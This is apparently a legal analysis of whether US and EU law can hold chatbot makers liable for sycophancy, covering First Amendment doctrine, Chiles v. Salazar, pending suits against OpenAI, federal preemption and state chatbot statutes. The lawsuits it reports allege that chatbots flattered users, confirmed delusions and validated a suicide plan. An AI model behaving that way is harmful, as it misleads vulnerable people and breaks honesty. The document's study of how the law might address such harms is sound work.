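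A claim limited to delusions, suicide and dangerous medical decisions is safer from a First Amendment challenge than one covering agreement in general. If a user asks whether she was right to leave her church, a jury that found the chatbot too supportive would be taking a side on religion and family. There is no comparable public debate when a chatbot agrees with a man's delusion that his neighbor is signaling to him with a porch light.

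### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Content-based rules usually face strict scrutiny, which few survive. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning no less restrictive measure would work as well.

Preventing suicide and psychosis is a compelling interest, but making people readier to apologize probably isn't. The evidence is a bigger problem. In the video-game case, California relied on studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court found that most showed only a correlation and that the effects were small. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so their experiments could show causation, but they measured attitudes after short conversations. The evidence on psychosis consists mainly of case reports.

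A company would also propose less restrictive measures, such as a warning, parental controls or a setting for blunter answers. A state could cite the experiment in which a warning banner did little and add that a delusional user won't choose the blunter setting. A general ban on flattery would still fail, because it would cover harmless praise for a poem. A duty not to endorse a suicide plan, or a delusion that the user is about to act on, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

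A law against encouraging suicide can violate the First Amendment. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the conviction of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. Applying strict scrutiny, the court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which could include telling someone how to do it. By that reasoning, Adam Raine's parents would face a weaker First Amendment objection to a claim over ChatGPT's discussion of methods than to one over its remark that his chosen date was "symbolic," which is the better example of excessive validation.

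Intermediate scrutiny, which generally applies to rules that do not depend on content, is easier to satisfy. The rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. This test would probably apply to a cap on a teenager's daily use, a pause after two hours or a limit on memory, because each works the same way whether the chatbot flatters or scolds. A court that accepted the comparison with Austin's signs might also apply it to a requirement that ratings not follow the user's mood. That requirement would have a good chance of surviving, since the company could still have its chatbot praise or criticize any plan.

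### *Chiles v. Salazar* and professional speech

States have long regulated what doctors and therapists do, but the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it much less likely that they have more freedom to regulate a chatbot because it behaves like a therapist. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who used only conversation, challenged the ban as it applied to her.

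On March 31, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 for her. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado was regulating speech based on viewpoint, even though the state called the therapy a treatment. The Court reversed the lower courts for applying a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the ban could survive strict scrutiny.

Chatbot makers can use much of this opinion. NetChoice, a technology trade group, reads it as the end of attempts to relabel speech as conduct, and "design defect" could be the next label courts reject. The Court also refused to give professionals' speech less protection than other people's. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticizes the decision for weakening states' power to protect children from harmful therapy. In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described a broad medical consensus against the therapy. If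 such a consensus did not persuade the Court to apply a more lenient test to Colorado's law, a state can expect little deference on sycophancy, where experts still disagree about the definition.

In a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, Justice Elena Kagan imagined the reverse of Colorado's law, a ban on therapy that affirms a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and said that the First Amendment would apply in the same way. A rule that barred chatbots from affirming a transgender teenager would therefore be viewpoint-based, even if its drafters called the affirmation sycophantic. But Kagan suggested that courts might be more lenient toward health care rules that depend on content without favoring a side. A duty to give suicidal users a crisis line's number might be such a rule.

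Part of the opinion also helps injured users. Colorado had compared its ban to malpractice suits, in which patients recover for bad advice. Gorsuch rejected the comparison because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and such strict requirements may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado, by contrast, could fine Chiles or take her license without showing that she had hurt anyone.

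The same distinction weakens a state's usual advantage of collecting civil penalties without proving an individual injury. Penalties for the flattering replies themselves would resemble Colorado's fines. The woman with the blood thinner could argue that her claim has the safeguards Gorsuch described, because she would have to prove a defect or carelessness and show that it caused her stroke. A company would reply that malpractice law covers professionals who have accepted a patient, and that it never agreed to be her doctor.

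### Fraud, crime and the training objective

The exception for misleading commercial speech covers the states' claims about OpenAI's advertisements, but usually not those about the chatbot's answers. Courts define commercial speech mainly as speech that proposes a sale. Charging for a chatbot does not make all its answers advertisements, just as charging for a novel does not make the novel one. The exception does apply when ChatGPT assures someone that his discovery is real and then tells him to subscribe, as Florida alleges it did with Allan Brooks.

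Speech integral to a crime is also unprotected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI would not concede that. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. Under that ruling, words alone can be criminal when they overcome a vulnerable person's will, but Carter knew what her boyfriend was doing and wanted him to continue. Prosecutors would have to show that a company whose employees never read the chat had a comparable state of mind. This exception therefore fits better when a chatbot helps plan an attack than when it merely agrees with an angry man.

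Plaintiffs could challenge the training objective instead of the chatbot's words. They might argue that a company was careless to reward user approval without checking accuracy, whatever opinions the model ended up expressing. Gorsuch notes that a city may enforce a ban on outdoor fires against someone who burns a flag, because the ban has nothing to do with the flag's message. A limit on reward signals is similar in that it applies before the model produces any message. But the limit is meant to keep the model's output from misleading people, whereas a fire is dangerous regardless of any message it conveys.

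In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of prescription records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech. Using customers' ratings to tailor a chatbot's answers looks similar, which adds to the difficulty. A plaintiff could respond that Vermont had singled out drug marketers while letting others use the same records, whereas a rule about training could cover every chatbot maker. This is probably the best argument for separating design from speech, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

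### The Florida State University suit

Vandana Joshi's federal suit against OpenAI raises several of these issues. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the April 2025 Florida State shooting. Brown's (2026) *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* lists her claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*, she alleges that ChatGPT "flattered" and "praised" the accused gunman, who had told it about his loneliness and depression. He also discussed Nazism and earlier mass shootings with it. He has pleaded not guilty to murder.

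OpenAI says publicly that ChatGPT gave factual responses and is not responsible for the crime. Brown agrees, saying that the information was neutral and that the questions did not obviously suggest murder. Joshi has told the court that the company can't shield its conduct with the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss has been reported.

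The defense is stronger against some of her allegations than others. The First Amendment broadly protects accurate public information, such as the busiest hours at a student union, even when a criminal later uses it. It also protects praise for a lonely student, unless that praise amounts to incitement or knowing assistance. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported that Florida makes a claim of knowing assistance in its own suit, which accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

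Joshi's most promising argument, reported in PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, is that OpenAI should have built a system to recognize an imminent threat and alert someone who could call the police. This argument has little to do with what ChatGPT said, because a company can breach that duty without its chatbot expressing any opinion. The duty would raise questions about users' privacy and about how many innocent people the system would report, but a judge would not have to decide how agreeable ChatGPT may be. Winning on this argument would therefore not establish that excessive validation is unlawful.

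The other 2026 suits have not settled the point either. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg's April ruling in the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate concerned whether to wait for the state courts. The coordinated California cases have produced no ruling on speech. OpenAI may also find it awkward to press both its First Amendment and Section 230 defenses. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who says that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI would strengthen Calo's argument by claiming the output as its own expression.

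### What could a court order?

Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, an injunction controls what a company does next, and courts are especially wary of orders that forbid speech in advance. Garcia asked for an order that would have changed how Character.AI's chatbots talk to users. According to AEI, Character Technologies argued in its motion to dismiss that such an order would violate its users' right to receive speech.

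An order about a chatbot's wording would be the hardest to defend. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against repeating statements that had been found defamatory at trial. But a chatbot seldom repeats the same sentence to the next user, so a judge would have to describe a class of future replies. An order not to flatter users would be too vague and would cover too much protected speech. A judge could instead prohibit the chatbot from telling a user who has described a suicide plan that the plan makes sense. That order would be clear enough to obey and might survive strict scrutiny after a trial that proved the danger, but it would not cover most sycophancy.

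Courts can require disclosure more easily. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to include factual and uncontroversial information in their commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A court could order a company to publish its chatbot's measured rate of sycophancy, or to say in its advertisements that the chatbot often sides with users who are wrong. The company would object if the definition of sycophancy were disputed, so the order should name the test and require the company to report the result. Requiring the company to call its product "manipulative" would be much harder, because that is an opinion.

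An order requiring a company to test each model and admit an auditor falls between these two. It does not prohibit any reply, and the results could expose a problem that a warning would only mention. But it still carries constitutional risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies report on, and plan to reduce, the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought the state was making companies judge lawful content on its behalf. A sycophancy audit would be easier to defend if it measured whether answers change with the user's stated opinion, and if a judge imposed it on one company after proof of a violation.

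The order's consequences matter as much as the test. An order that only requires the company to publish its score resembles a disclosure requirement, but one that bars it from releasing a model that scores above 5 percent limits agreement indirectly, and the company would call the threshold a speech code. A judge could weaken that objection by letting the company choose its own fix and by limiting the threshold to conversations about delusions, self-harm and prescribed drugs.

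Sometimes a court can protect people without regulating what a chatbot says. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her allegation that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no." OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The block restricted one man's access to ChatGPT, which raises a separate free-speech question, but it did not limit what the model could say to anyone else.

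## Could federal policy block state claims, and what do new statutes add?

Nearly every claim against a chatbot maker rests on state law, so a company could defeat many of them at once through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, and Congress can state in a statute which state laws it overrides. Courts can also find that Congress overrode state law by implication, either because it regulated a whole field and left states no room, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

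A federal agency can preempt state law only with power Congress gave it, and a president cannot preempt state law simply by issuing an order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not informed of their treaty right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because only Congress could turn that kind of treaty obligation into domestic law.

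### The December 2025 order and the White House framework

*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations from a pending bill, and an attempt to add a moratorium to a defense bill also failed. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025.

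The order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) instructs the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws may lose some federal broadband money. It also directs the FTC to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models."

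These instructions concern state AI laws, not general tort or consumer protection law, so a judge could not dismiss *Raine* because of them. Even to challenge an AI law, the task force needs a legal ground that existed before the order. One suggested ground is that states are regulating commerce beyond their borders. A company could likewise argue that one California jury would in effect redesign ChatGPT for the whole country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

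On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the order called for. It recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. As written, the framework would preserve most of the claims against OpenAI.

The White House also recommended barring states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which could block some state claims. If "penalizing" included awarding damages, OpenAI could use such a rule against the families of people killed at Florida State University or the estate of Suzanne Adams, because a user committed each killing. The rule would help OpenAI less in *Raine*, since suicide is generally not a crime.

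### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted the framework. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none had displaced state law as of early December 2026.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those "related to AI development." That phrase might cover more than the AI-specific laws it seems to describe, because the Supreme Court has read similar words broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court held that a federal statute preempting state laws "relating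 to" airline fares, routes and services barred attorneys general from using their general consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements.

A federal law that preempts state consumer statutes may still leave tort claims intact. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard, and her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing their own boat-safety "law or regulation." The Court held that this phrase did not cover an ordinary tort claim, partly because a separate clause of the statute expressly preserved such claims. A preemption bill's effect on a suit over sycophantic training could therefore depend on the bill's exact wording and on whether it included a similar clause.

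Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators on a September Senate proposal wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A preemption clause limited to AI laws would not affect general tort law. But if Congress defined the care an AI company owes, the company would argue that a state jury could not demand more. Plaintiffs would want the bill to define the federal duty as a minimum.

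Bills not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow.

### Would a curb on flattery change "truthful" output?

On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC responded to the president's order with a proposal on undisclosed steering, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the agency gets from deception to preemption. The agency reasons that AI companies lead people to expect answers that serve the user's own objectives, so a company that secretly steers its answers toward another goal deceives them, even if it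 does so to obey a state law. On this view, a state law that requires such deception conflicts with the FTC Act. The agency's main example is Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which it fears will push companies to alter accurate answers.

The argument has an obvious gap, because a company can tell users what it has changed, and the FTC accepts that a sufficiently prominent disclosure prevents deception. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that a company could then obey both state and federal law. That leaves the FTC with the theory that state law is an obstacle to federal goals. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could argue that states make hidden distortion more likely by demanding changes that are hard to disclose fully. But Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this branch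 of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

A court would not have to defer to the FTC's view anyway. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The drug's maker argued that federal approval of its label blocked her Vermont failure-to-warn claim, and the Food and Drug Administration had endorsed that position in the introduction to a regulation. The Supreme Court upheld her verdict and gave the agency's opinion no weight, partly because the agency had not let states or the public comment on it. The FTC did invite comments, but a policy statement still lacks the force of a regulation.

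The FTC's reasoning mostly helps the states on sycophancy. A rule that led a chatbot to warn the woman with the blood thinner about strokes would make the chatbot's answer more truthful, so to challenge the rule, the company would have to argue that the flattering answer was accurate.

A badly written rule could fit the theory better. Suppose a state limited how often a chatbot may agree with people who say someone is watching them. A woman whose former husband hid a tracker in her car would be right, and a chatbot required to express doubt would give her a worse answer. A state can avoid this problem by restricting only agreement that the facts do not support.

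In many conversations, though, nobody can say what the truthful output would be. Sayyed observes that a request for advice about a marriage has many defensible answers. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, 2026) goes further, arguing that companies cannot build a useful model without making choices, so no unaltered output exists for a state to distort. This answers the preemption theory well, but it supports a First Amendment defense. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) treat OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4o less flattering as a "subjective editorial decision." If they are right, a state may not be free to order such a change, even though OpenAI was free to make it.

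### What state chatbot laws add

Under general law, a court decides after an injury how a chatbot should have behaved. A statute can set the duty in advance, without waiting for judges to agree whether a chatbot is a product. States have been trying to write such statutes. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) counts about 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, though most such bills fail and many of the rest are narrow.

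California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT may qualify, because the exemption for business and productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

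Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can seek an injunction and attorney's fees. The statute also preserves claims under other laws, so a company that follows it can still face a design-defect suit. But SB 243 does not mention flattery. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part.

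Another California law from 2025, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

The clearest language on excessive validation comes from a California bill that failed. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy" or the child's safety, and optimizing engagement at the expense of the required safeguards. The attorney general could have sought penalties, and injured children could have sued through their parents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, fearing that it would lead companies to withdraw chatbots from minors altogether. His concern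 had some basis, because almost any language model is capable of validating a false belief at least once.

AB 1064 would still have given courts a fairly definite test, because an expert can check the claims a chatbot agrees with against the facts. The later California bill SB 1119 defines "excessively sycophantic" conduct by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and choices, which is harder to measure. That definition has the advantage of covering advice on questions with no correct answer.

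Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, restricts flattery based on its purpose. With minors, companies must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques," including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use." These techniques also include pretending to be distressed when a child wants to leave and encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents. A company could answer that the praise was a by-product of training and wasn't designed to do anything. The state would then need internal documents showing that the company knew flattery kept children talking.

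Washington's attorney general and private plaintiffs can both enforce the law through the state's Consumer Protection Act. But that act allows private suits only for injury to business or property. A family could recover the price of a subscription, but would have to use tort law to seek compensation for a death.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, protects adults as well as children. Companies must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law would have done little for the man with the porch light, because his chatbot could have given him the required reminders and still kept confirming the pattern in the flashes.

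A duty of loyalty would come closer to addressing sycophancy. North Carolina's SB 624, a 2025 bill, would have required chatbot companies to put users' interests ahead of their own interest in engagement, much as a trustee must put a beneficiary first. The duty suits flattery because the complaint is that the adviser has a conflict of interest. But courts would have to decide what each user's interests are, which is no easier than deciding how much validation is excessive.

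Statutes that name flattery are also more exposed to attack than the general laws they supplement, because federal preemption bills target this kind of AI law and because a rule against praise depends on the content of speech. Limiting the rule to children reduces both risks. The president's order told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, although it did not exempt those laws from the Justice Department's task force. With that limit, most adults would still have to rely on general law.

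### The AI LEAD Act and Section 230

Congress could also help plaintiffs. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive that liability.

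The bill would settle the question that divided the judges in the social media cases, at least for the federal claim. Its definition of harm includes psychological anguish, which would help users whose injuries are not physical. A plaintiff would ordinarily still have to prove a reasonable alternative design, as under the Restatement. The bill would override only conflicting state law and would let states provide stronger protections, so a plaintiff in California could still rely on the state rule that makes the company justify its design.

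A statute that defines chatbots as products would not remove the First Amendment defense, because books and video games are also products. The bill would help most with claims about testing, warnings and detecting users in crisis.

Other proposals would limit or repeal Section 230. A 2023 bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have removed the immunity from claims involving generative AI. Many lawyers already believe the immunity doesn't cover text that a chatbot composed, so for such text the bill would mostly have confirmed their view. It could have mattered more for a chatbot that selects alarming articles by other people. In December 2025, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed repealing Section 230 entirely after two years. That would remove the defense from chatbot cases, but it would also expose every website to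 suits over what its users post, which makes it a disproportionate way to settle a narrow question about AI.

### The European comparison

The European Union has answered some questions that American courts are still debating. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people can recover for "medically recognised damage to psychological health" without proving that the company was careless. Such damage could include a psychotic episode but would not include ordinary hurt feelings.

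The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. This could help a user whose case depends on how a company trained its model. But under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot maker will argue that flattery is information, much as the publisher in *Winter* argued about its mushroom guide.

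European consumer law addresses vulnerable users more directly than the American unfairness test does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets a court judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity," if the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect. A state suing under the American test has to raise users' vulnerability as part of the argument about whether they could have avoided the harm.

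The practice must also distort an economic decision. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely man's attachment to sell him an upgrade would easily meet that requirement. A free chatbot that confirms a user's delusion is a less obvious case, but the European Commission's guidance treats a decision to keep using an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as economic. On that reading, a user's decision to stay up all night discussing the delusion with the chatbot could also qualify.
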